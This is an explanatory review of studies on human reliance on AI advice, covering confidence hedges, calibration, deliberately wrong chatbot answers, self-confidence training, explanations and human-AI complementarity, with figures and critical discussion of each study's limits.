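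Random hedges could help because they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Their accuracy was about the same on both (76% and 74%), so the hedges may have made them more careful with every answer. Such caution is useful when an AI is wrong half the time, but with a far more accurate AI it would take extra time and prevent few errors.

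The evidence that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones is thin. When Kim and colleagues compared people who saw first-person hedges with people who saw impersonal ones, only willingness to use the AI differed significantly. The drop in agreement between unhedged and hedged answers was larger with impersonal hedges (from 85% to 71%) than with first-person ones (from 80% to 73%). Agreement with unhedged answers was higher in the impersonal group than in the group that never saw a hedge, perhaps because people took the absence of a hedge as reassurance. Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* presents first-person hedges as a way to reduce over-reliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users.

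### One phrase, many readings

Whether people rely on a chatbot's answer depends greatly on its phrasing. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% on "I am certain it's". Every percentage in the results is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between similar phrases may be due to chance.

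Averages also hide disagreement about what a phrase means. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, studied this in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. They had GPT-5 mini write answers with varying degrees of certainty, and recruited ten native speakers of each language to read 80 of them. For each one, readers gave the lowest and highest probability of being right that the AI seemed to assign to it. This is a narrower question than the one Steyvers and colleagues asked, because readers can recognise that an AI sounds sure without believing it.

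Readers' ranges were 22 to 29 percentage points wide on average, depending on the language, so Terranova and colleagues treat a hedge as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to the ranges for each phrase. If reader i gives a range from lᵢ to uᵢ, and F(x) is the share of the curve that lies below x, they choose the curve that maximises

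Σ log[F(uᵢ) − F(lᵢ)]

In other words, they look for the curve that places as much probability as possible inside the readers' ranges.

For 11% of phrases, the readers' ranges split into groups with a gap between them. This happened most often in Japanese, for 25% of phrases. One of these was a double hedge meaning "I can't assert it, but it may be A", which some readers apparently took to mean almost no confidence and others low to moderate confidence.

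Speakers of different languages disagreed most about the least and most certain phrases. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the least certain phrases than speakers of the other five languages did, and Japanese speakers read less confidence into the most certain phrases than everyone else. However, GPT-5 mini wrote a separate set of phrases in each language, so differences between the phrases may explain some of the disagreement. Only seven to ten readers per language passed the attention checks. Those checks removed people who gave unexpected ratings to strongly worded phrases, so readers in general may disagree even more.

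### Whether hedges follow the model's confidence

Even a reader who interprets every hedge as intended will misjudge the model's confidence if the hedges don't match it. Terranova and colleagues tested whether they match in 23 versions of openly available models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), making them much smaller than the leading chatbots.

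Internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, then hedges, and finally the percentages that the models stated. These percentages tended to be multiples of five and were sometimes below 25% on questions with four options, where a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right.

The models' internal probabilities were also less well calibrated when the prompt asked for a hedge. The calibration error averaged 0.11 when the models gave only a letter, and 0.28 when the prompt also showed examples of hedged answers and asked for a hedge. Across all the methods, calibration was best in English, though its lead over French was not statistically significant.

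The order changed when five of the models answered in their own words without seeing any options, with a calibration error of 0.49 for hedges and 0.54 for the average probability of the words in the answer. Neither measure was useful, with areas under the curve of 0.56 and 0.55. The average word probability partly reflects how predictable the phrasing is, and common filler words can raise it. Researchers can read a model's confidence fairly directly from the probability it gives a single answer letter, but simple word probabilities are a poor guide to it in the open-ended answers that most people ask chatbots for.

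A model might also use hedges in its own consistent way. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident, readers could learn to interpret the word, much as participants in *Learning to Trust* learned to interpret overconfident scores. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They sampled several answers to each question and calculated

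internal confidence in a sentence = 1 − (sampled answers that contradict it ÷ all sampled answers)

For each model and set of questions, they then averaged this figure over all the sentences containing a given hedge to get that hedge's typical confidence level.

For GPT-5, a hedge's typical confidence level differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by an average of 0.11 when the questions came from the same set and 0.26 when they came from a different one. A reader who had learned what GPT-5's "probably" meant in one subject would often misread it in another. The differences were smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.08 and 0.12, but partly because its hedges all had similar typical confidence levels. The standard deviation of those levels was only 8% of the mean, so the choice of hedge conveyed little about the model's confidence.

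For most of the models, hedges ranked in a similar order across subjects, but much of this similarity came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge. Readers can learn more from whether such a model hedges than from which hedge it uses. But even whether it hedges only indicates how consistently it would repeat its answer, and a model can consistently repeat a mistake.

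GPT-5.4, the strongest model in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026), can put a probability into words when someone supplies the numbers, so at least for this model, the problem does not seem to be a lack of suitable vocabulary. The researchers gave nine models sets of 100 simulated predictions, such as estimates of the chance of a flood, and asked for one of seven phrases ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 for choosing stronger phrases as the probability rose. The task did not involve the model's confidence in its own answers.

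GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 at describing how certain the prediction itself was, which depended on how tightly the 100 estimates clustered. That score may be too low, because similar phrases could be reasonable for all the sets of estimates behind a prediction near 50%. The standard deviation of those simulated estimates was under 2 percentage points in the tightest sets and about 7 in the loosest. The score rose to 0.57 when the researchers used the variance of the estimates as the standard.

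Another approach is to rewrite a finished answer so that its hedges match a separate measure of confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that this produced better-calibrated wording than prompting a model to hedge. The rewritten hedges can only be as good as that measure, and the most reliable measure required sampling the model's answer several times, which takes a lot of computation.

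In a long answer, readers also need to know which claims to doubt and what to do about them. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that ranks doubtful passages, explains why each is doubtful and suggests a response. In a trial with 18 people, checking was more efficient with the tool than with confidence cues alone.

### Checking and challenging in real conversations

Records of ordinary chatbot use show how often people question an answer when no experimenter has asked them to judge it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from 2023 to 2025, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Users had either shared the conversations publicly or agreed to their collection. In 368,644 exchanges, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation.

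A language model classified each of these replies as checking the answer (asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?"), challenging it (disputing it or offering a correction) or accepting it (carrying on without doing either). Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the replies.

The answers often appealed to authority without giving readers anything to check. Software flagged appeals to research, reports or experts in 31.9% of the answers, while 1.33% included a web address. In a small audit, only about two-thirds of the flagged appeals were genuine, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. The 1.33% may be too low, because the saved records omit some of the sources that users saw on screen. In the records from Perplexity, a search chatbot, 40% of the answers with citation-like wording had no source attached.

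Uncertain wording was only weakly linked to what users did next. After adjusting for topic, answer length, model and other factors, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high when the answer contained uncertain wording. At that rate, users who normally checked 10 answers for every 100 they accepted would check 11. The ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. In conversations about technical help, uncertain wording was associated with slightly more checking relative to accepting (1.08 times) but less challenging (0.86 times).

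Scepticism also varied with the kind of conversation. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, people in the most sceptical tenth checked or challenged the chatbot in more than 70% of those replies. This group included about 14% of technical-help conversations and 5% of conversations about writing.

The weak link between hedges and checking is consistent with Kim and colleagues' experiment. Their participants responded to hedges partly by searching the internet, and a chat log does not record such searches. A user who looked up the answer elsewhere, found it was right and moved on would count as accepting it. So would someone who doubted the answer but didn't care enough to ask, and someone who believed it completely. People who stopped replying are missing from the data, including any who left because they no longer trusted the chatbot.

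Biswas and Lin also did not measure whether the answers were right, so we cannot tell over-reliance from appropriate reliance using the logs. Users questioned 28.7% of the answers, which may have been more than necessary if most were right, or far too few if many were wrong. Even then, some of the answers they questioned may have been right.

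## Wrong chatbot answers and users' confidence in themselves

Records of ordinary conversations show how often people question a chatbot, but not how often they should have. Researchers can find that out by deciding in advance when a chatbot will be wrong and seeing who follows it. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example of such a problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

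Their three experiments included 1,372 people, who each worked on seven problems of this kind. Most could choose whether to consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half of the problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each time with a short justification.

### Consulted problems and all problems

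In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. Those working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly. These figures include the problems on which people never asked the chatbot anything.

People consulted the chatbot on about 53% of the problems. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* repeats this figure but omits that it covers only the problems on which people consulted the chatbot. People consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer on about 42% (0.528 × 0.798) of all the problems on which it was set to be wrong.

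Even the 42% overstates the harm, because many of these people would have made the same mistake alone. The chatbot's errors lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all problems. If they affected only the 52.8% of problems on which people consulted it, they lowered accuracy on those problems by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). On that assumption, for every 100 wrong answers people read, they followed about 80 but got only about 27 fewer problems right than they would have alone.

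Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Those with access rated their overall confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for those without it. Their accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, was only about 5 points higher. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not noticeably less confident.

### What payment and feedback changed

The second experiment added a 30-second limit for some participants, which lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot. In the third, 450 people worked online. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every problem whether they had been right. Everyone solved one problem without the chatbot for comparison.

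| Accuracy | No chatbot | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Among people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, payment and feedback raised the share who overrode it from 20.0% to 42.3%. People given payment and feedback also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious of the chatbot.

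However, payment and feedback also improved people's unaided answers, because people tried harder or learned from the feedback. Wrong advice left accuracy about 12 points below the unaided level in the ordinary group and about 19 points below it in the paid group. This comparison is rough because it uses only one unaided problem per person, but it shows no sign that the harm shrank. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

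### Surrender or reasonable reliance

Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives part of the work to a tool but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator.

Their measure doesn't capture this difference directly. Of the problems on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they counted 73.2% as surrender, because people gave the chatbot's answer, and 19.7% as offloading, because people overrode it and were right. In the other 7.1%, people overrode it but were still wrong. Someone who worked through a problem, fell for the tempting answer and then found that the chatbot agreed would still count as having surrendered.

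It is also arguably reasonable for these users to follow a source that is usually right. Shaw and Nave themselves write that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Under the decision rule that Guo and colleagues describe, a person who is 60% sure of her answer should switch if she expects the chatbot to be right 90% of the time, because when the two disagree, the chatbot is about 86% likely to be right. Participants without feedback could not know that the researchers had made the chatbot far less reliable than this.

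The best reply is that people could have checked the answers. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Anyone who does this sum can reject the answer without knowing how reliable the chatbot is. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to be misled, which suggests that the ability to check mattered. People also overrode the chatbot more often when they received payment and feedback, but this is weaker evidence because the feedback also showed them that the chatbot was often wrong, which is a good reason to rely on it less.

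In the experiments, most people who consulted a chatbot that gave wrong answers missed errors they could have caught. This doesn't show that they had stopped thinking, or that checking every answer would have been worth the effort if the chatbot had been as reliable as they probably assumed.

### Fewer answers of "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether AI advice also affects people's decision to answer at all. In five experiments, 3,132 people received the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Unlike the puzzle solvers, who had to give an answer, they could leave an answer blank or say that they didn't know.

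The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that a language model would invent answers. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. In the first four experiments, participants with AI could request its answer to each question, and in the fifth the answer appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for "I don't know".

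| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: live AI answers | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 2: saved AI answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 3: unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3: paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4: unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4: paid, with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5: unpaid, automatic advice | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
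| 5: paid, automatic advice | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The AI led people to replace both right answers and answers of "I don't know" with wrong ones. In the unpaid half of experiment 3, right answers fell by 18 percentage points and "I don't know" answers fell by 16.

In Experiment 3, people without AI or payment rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and were right 28% of the time. Unpaid people with AI rated their confidence at 75.9 and were right 10% of the time. Payment barely changed the ratings of people with AI (73.5). The Next Web reports this rise in confidence alongside the fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, but the two results come from different experiments with different participants.

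Payment restored only a little of people's willingness to say "I don't know". It had no detectable effect in experiment 3, where the researchers explained the payment rule once. In experiments 4 and 5, it raised the share of "I don't know" answers by about 6 percentage points among people with AI, which still left them more than 30 points below people without it. Accuracy with AI rose by 5 to 7 points, and people who could choose whether to get advice requested it less often. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, so some of the accuracy gain may have come from that rather than from better use of their own memory.

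Under the payment rule, people gained as much for a right answer as they lost for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile if their chance of being right was above 50%. Someone who was 73.5% sure should therefore have answered. If the ratings are taken as probabilities, people with AI chose sensibly given what they believed, but they badly misjudged their chance of being right.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that, and a film question looks like something a chatbot would get right. Marcoccia and colleagues also propose that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. The experiments don't distinguish this from ordinary trust in the AI's accuracy, which would produce the same results.

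### Assistants that are usually right

Errors planted this often make AI advice look more harmful than it would normally be. The first puzzle experiment gives a rough idea of how much. If people treated a more reliable chatbot in the same way, and it was right on a share p of the problems, their accuracy would be

71.0% × p + 31.5% × (1 − p)

The chatbot would raise people's scores above the 45.8% they got without help if it was right more than 36% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, they would score about 67%. In every 100 problems, they would make about 26 errors where the chatbot could have given them the right answer and about 7 where it was wrong. Under-reliance would cause more errors than over-reliance, mainly because people consulted the chatbot on only about half of the problems.

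The film results depend even more on which model is used. Marcoccia and colleagues also put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three got the hardest question wrong but were often right on the others, so participants who followed them as readily as they followed the study's chatbot would probably have scored higher than people without AI.

Other research also suggests that following a chatbot can help or harm people. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. People can also underuse good advice, as they did in research described in the University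 of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026).

The inflated confidence seems more likely to carry over. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports an experiment in which people using AI outperformed those without it but overestimated their scores, even when they were paid for accuracy. They were highly confident in their wrong answers as well as their right ones. Users of an assistant that rarely errs also have few chances to notice a mistake, so they may check its answers even less than these participants did.

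### Self-confidence before the advice

AI advice can change people's confidence, but their initial confidence may also affect whether they want advice and follow it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) found that requests for AI advice in an event-planning task were associated with lower self-confidence and higher confidence in the AI. *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* (Dolan, 2025) describes research on perceptual judgements in which people's confidence was a better predictor than their accuracy of whether they would change their minds.

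*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of supporting people who use AI advice. In one experiment, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. They gave an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw an AI's answer. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past.

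The students' first answers differed from the AI's in 206 cases. They switched to the AI's answer in 81.8% of the cases where their initial confidence was 1 and in 35.9% of those where it was 5. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of switching by about 42%, after adjusting for whether the student and the AI were right. At that rate, a student with an 80% chance of switching would have a 70% chance if she were one point more confident.

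This strong association doesn't prove that confidence made students resist the advice. Cohen and colleagues measured confidence without changing it, and ran this analysis after seeing the data. More confident students may also have been more stubborn, or had better reasons for particular answers.

Students who resisted the AI's advice were not necessarily making a mistake, either. The accuracy figures in the paper imply that the AI was wrong in 98 of the 206 cases, so a student who kept her answer because she was sure of it could have been right or wrong. Self-confidence improves reliance on AI only if people are more confident when their own answers are right.

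### Training people to judge their own accuracy

If badly calibrated self-confidence leads to poor reliance, correcting it should help. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are You Really Sure?*, using the same kind of income predictions from census data as Zhang and colleagues. Among 94 people who received AI advice but no training, those whose confidence matched their accuracy less well showed more over-reliance and more under-reliance on the advice.

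The researchers next compared three ways of improving calibration, with 241 people who had no AI:

- Some participants had to name facts that favoured the opposite answer, and the likeliest reason for being wrong, before rating their confidence.
- Others could bet up to 10 coins on each prediction.
- A third group made 20 practice predictions and learned after each one whether they had been right and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough. They then saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

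Considering the opposite answer and practising with feedback both improved calibration compared with no training, but betting did not. People found considering the opposite more mentally demanding. Untrained participants were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the two successful groups did.

In the final experiment, 57 people practised with feedback and 60 did not. Everyone then made 20 predictions with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. In the group given feedback, people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely, and when they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the answer held with more confidence, whether it was their own or the AI's. They under-relied on the AI less and their final answers were more accurate, but their over-reliance did not change detectably.

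Better self-knowledge may not explain the trained group's higher accuracy. The practice predictions also taught people about the task, and the trained group was already right 78% of the time before seeing any advice. Ma and colleagues also used the traditional scoring scheme, which ignores people's first answers. Under that scheme, people who are more accurate alone can appear to under-rely on the AI less even if they never follow it. On a stricter measure, which counts only cases where the first answer and the AI disagreed, accuracy did not improve significantly.

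Going with the user's or the AI's answer, whichever has higher confidence, can also lead to errors. When the AI gave a wrong answer with high confidence or a right answer with low confidence, trained participants made more errors than untrained ones. Self-confidence training therefore works best with an AI whose confidence scores are higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Later work has not settled how much such training helps. *Beyond Awareness* (2025) reports two further studies and concludes that designers should consider psychological traits, such as open-minded thinking, as well as calibration. In two experiments in *Knowing (not) to know*, experts could delegate each prediction to an AI, and some first saw explanations of how the AI made predictions. The explanations brought these experts' confidence closer to their own performance and led them to delegate more often.

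### When disagreement lowers confidence

Not all AI advice makes people more confident. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School, published in August 2026. After a short conversation, each of 440 participants decided how much money to give another player and predicted how much that player had given them. They rated their confidence in the prediction, saw what the researchers called an AI estimate, and predicted again. The estimate came from a script that always set it above or below the participant's own prediction.

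Confidence was lower after the advice, and it fell most among people who rejected it. The study had no group without advice, so part of the fall may have come from having to think again. People who reject advice also tend to start out more confident, and unusually high ratings often drop when people rate themselves again.

Soleimanof and Neufeld compared each person's confidence before and after contradictory advice, whereas the chatbot experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who didn't, and asked for confidence in an answer that the AI had often supplied. Participants in the chatbot experiments could also reasonably expect a chatbot to know more than they did about puzzles and films. Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had less reason to expect an AI to know more than they did about the generosity of someone they had just met.

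Both results could come from the same way of weighing advice. Suppose an adviser who is right 75% of the time disagrees with two people, and in each case one of the two answers is right. Someone who was 60% sure of her answer should now give the adviser's answer a 67% chance of being right, so she switches and is more confident than before. Someone who was 90% sure should keep his answer, but with only 75% confidence. A fall in confidence among people who reject advice can therefore be a sensible response to disagreement.

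Participants in the money-sharing experiment also differed in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Among those with a good match, 48% of the less confident moved towards the AI estimate, compared with 14% of the more confident. Confidence made less difference to whether people took the advice when the match was poor. The estimate was scripted, so the experiment can't show whether taking advice more often when less confident would lead to better decisions with a real adviser.

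## Whether explanations help people and machines decide better together

Explanations can make people feel they understand more without helping them find errors, as the charts explaining the job applicants' scores did. A stricter test is whether explanations help people and machines decide better together than either would alone, which is called complementarity.

In early experiments, people who received AI advice with an explanation usually did better than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight such studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that in every one the AI would have done better still by itself. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with help, while the AI scored 87%. An explanation could produce that gain just by persuading people to defer to the AI. A fairer test needs an AI that is no more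 accurate than its users, so that deferring to it doesn't raise their scores.

### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues ran such a test with 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with an AI that was right on 42 of them. Others answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test, with an AI that was right on 13. In pilot studies, people working alone had scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the law-school questions.

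One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI. For the law-school questions, it was an argument of up to two sentences prepared by one of the researchers. People judging reviews learned after each one whether they were right. They earned a bonus if they scored above 90%, which they couldn't do by always following the AI.

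People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence outscored both unaided people and the AI alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, they scored 89%, compared with 82% for unaided people and 84% for the AI. Their scores were 2% higher than those of unaided people on book reviews and 20% higher on the law-school questions. Explanations did not significantly improve scores on any task. On beer reviews, for example, people who saw highlights scored 88%.

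On beer reviews and law-school questions, people who saw explanations agreed with the AI more often, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. On book reviews, they did 5% better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people found those reviews easy. With 42 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones, accepting one percentage point more of the right ones offsets accepting five points more of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy can therefore stay level while people become noticeably worse at catching errors.

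The confidence scores may have left little for explanations to add. In each set of reviews, 7 of the AI's 8 errors were among the 25 reviews it was less confident about, so someone who checked only those would have seen nearly all the errors. The researchers also tried an "adaptive" explanation, which added evidence for the opposite answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less with its uncertain answers, but they were no more accurate overall, since doubting an answer does not by itself show which answer is right.

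Users valued explanations more than their results justified. Among people judging beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations prepared by a researcher found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores. The group that saw explanations was not significantly more accurate.

### Four assumptions

The argument that explanations help people catch errors depends on four assumptions:

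- Users read the explanation.
- The explanation is different when the advice is wrong.
- Users can see the difference.
- Checking the explanation takes less effort than solving the problem.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found that people often don't read explanations. Their 283 participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They first answered alone, then saw advice from an AI that was right on 11 of the 15, and answered again. Some got no explanation, while others saw which facts had influenced the AI, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text.

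In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who received it missed it. This was a severe test of attention, because the case was the easiest of the 15 and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. People generally spent about half as long on advice that agreed with them as on advice that did not. This saves time, but it means an explanation is unlikely to help when the person and the AI make the same mistake.

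Explanations of wrong answers may also look much like explanations of right ones. In the law-school task, the researchers deliberately wrote arguments for wrong options in the same tone and at about the same length as those for right ones. Highlights have a similar weakness, because a negative review often contains some positive words that software can highlight.

Explanations from language models may be more revealing. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams over 24 matches. On one type of question, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. A language model rated each explanation on how well it showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning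 was. The first rating predicted whether the AI was right with 76% accuracy and the second with 72%, so the explanations contained useful clues to the AI's errors.

However, only one feature, how well the explanation used evidence, was among the best predictors of both the AI's correctness and the players' choices. Whether an explanation contained quotations predicted with 70% accuracy whether players would choose it, and simple word overlap did so with 63% accuracy. When explanations cited specific clues from the question, players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. One team correctly dropped an answer that one AI supported with 95% confidence in favour of another AI's answer at 80%, because they trusted its citation more.

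The 12% is an association and does not prove that citing evidence improved decisions. The researchers did not vary the explanations, and good evidence may be easier to cite when the question is easy or the AI's answer is right. Explanations were also seldom the stated reason for a decision. When teams revised an answer, they relied on agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of cases and on explanations in 4.4%.

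Some explanations persuade people without helping them tell right advice from wrong. In the student experiment, text explanations multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 6.5 (plausible range 2 to 22). Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. People with experience of AI were better at telling the two apart, switching 51% and 37% of the time, but they also rejected more good advice. Across all groups, people switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong.

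### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by being right, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, and a user checks each explanation and solves the problem herself only when she finds a mistake. If checking takes 10 seconds and solving takes 60, she spends an average of 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 seconds per problem instead of 60. If checking takes 4 seconds and solving takes 5, she spends an average of 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 5 seconds, so the explanation saves her no time.

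Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with 731 people in five maze experiments. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the exit the AI had chosen. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path did not detectably change over-reliance. In mazes of 50 by 50, which take much longer to solve, it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, raised accuracy. Participants who got the path as written directions ("left, up, right") over-relied more than those who saw it highlighted, and about as much as those who got no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

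People also over-relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. In the last experiment, participants chose between full pay without an explanation and lower pay with one. They gave up more pay for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

These results are good evidence that the effort of checking matters, because the written and highlighted paths contained the same information. They also suggest why explanations added so little in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Most people can judge a beer review quickly without highlights, and following an argument about a law-school question may take as much effort as answering it.

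But the mazes satisfied the other assumptions unusually well. Every wrong answer came with a visible wall crossing that proved it wrong. A chart of the facts behind a student's predicted dropout lets the user confirm that the student's grades are low, but not that he will drop out. The maze results apply best to explanations that let people verify the answer itself, such as a route, a calculation or a quotation from a source.

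### Whether long experiments cause over-reliance

Another possibility is that the experiments themselves make people careless. Participants often judge dozens of cases in a row, which few people do in ordinary life. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, asked 47 people to identify occupations from 50 short biographies, with an AI that was wrong one time in five. Some did all 50 in one session, while the rest did them in ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart.

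In the single session, the share of people accepting a wrong answer rose from about 47% in the first block of five to 60% in the last, according to the researchers' statistical model. People also spent less and less time on each biography. Short sessions did not clearly solve the problem. On average, over-reliance was, if anything, higher in them than in the single session. It also rose from one short session to the next when participants saw explanations, and fell slightly when they did not.

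With so few participants, these differences are uncertain. Some participants also found the repeated sessions annoying, so splitting up the task may not have kept them fresh. Over-reliance might instead grow because people come to trust an AI as they use it, which would also happen outside experiments.

Fatigue alone cannot explain why explanations did no better than confidence scores, because both groups in that experiment judged the same number of cases. Fatigue could still matter if tired people stop reading explanations, but most participants in the student experiment missed the hidden instruction even though they had only 15 cases.

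### Results from hundreds of experiments

The quiz teams achieved complementarity. Their first answers were right 43% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59% of the time. Their final answers were right 82% of the time, better than the 78% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two AI answers. The organisers had commissioned questions meant to expose different weaknesses in people and AI, so the teammates had many chances to correct each other.

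Most experiments have had less success. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). The table breaks down this second comparison.

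| Experiments | Combination against the better of person and AI (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Only 34 of the results came from creative tasks, so the gain there could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Effects also varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular system.

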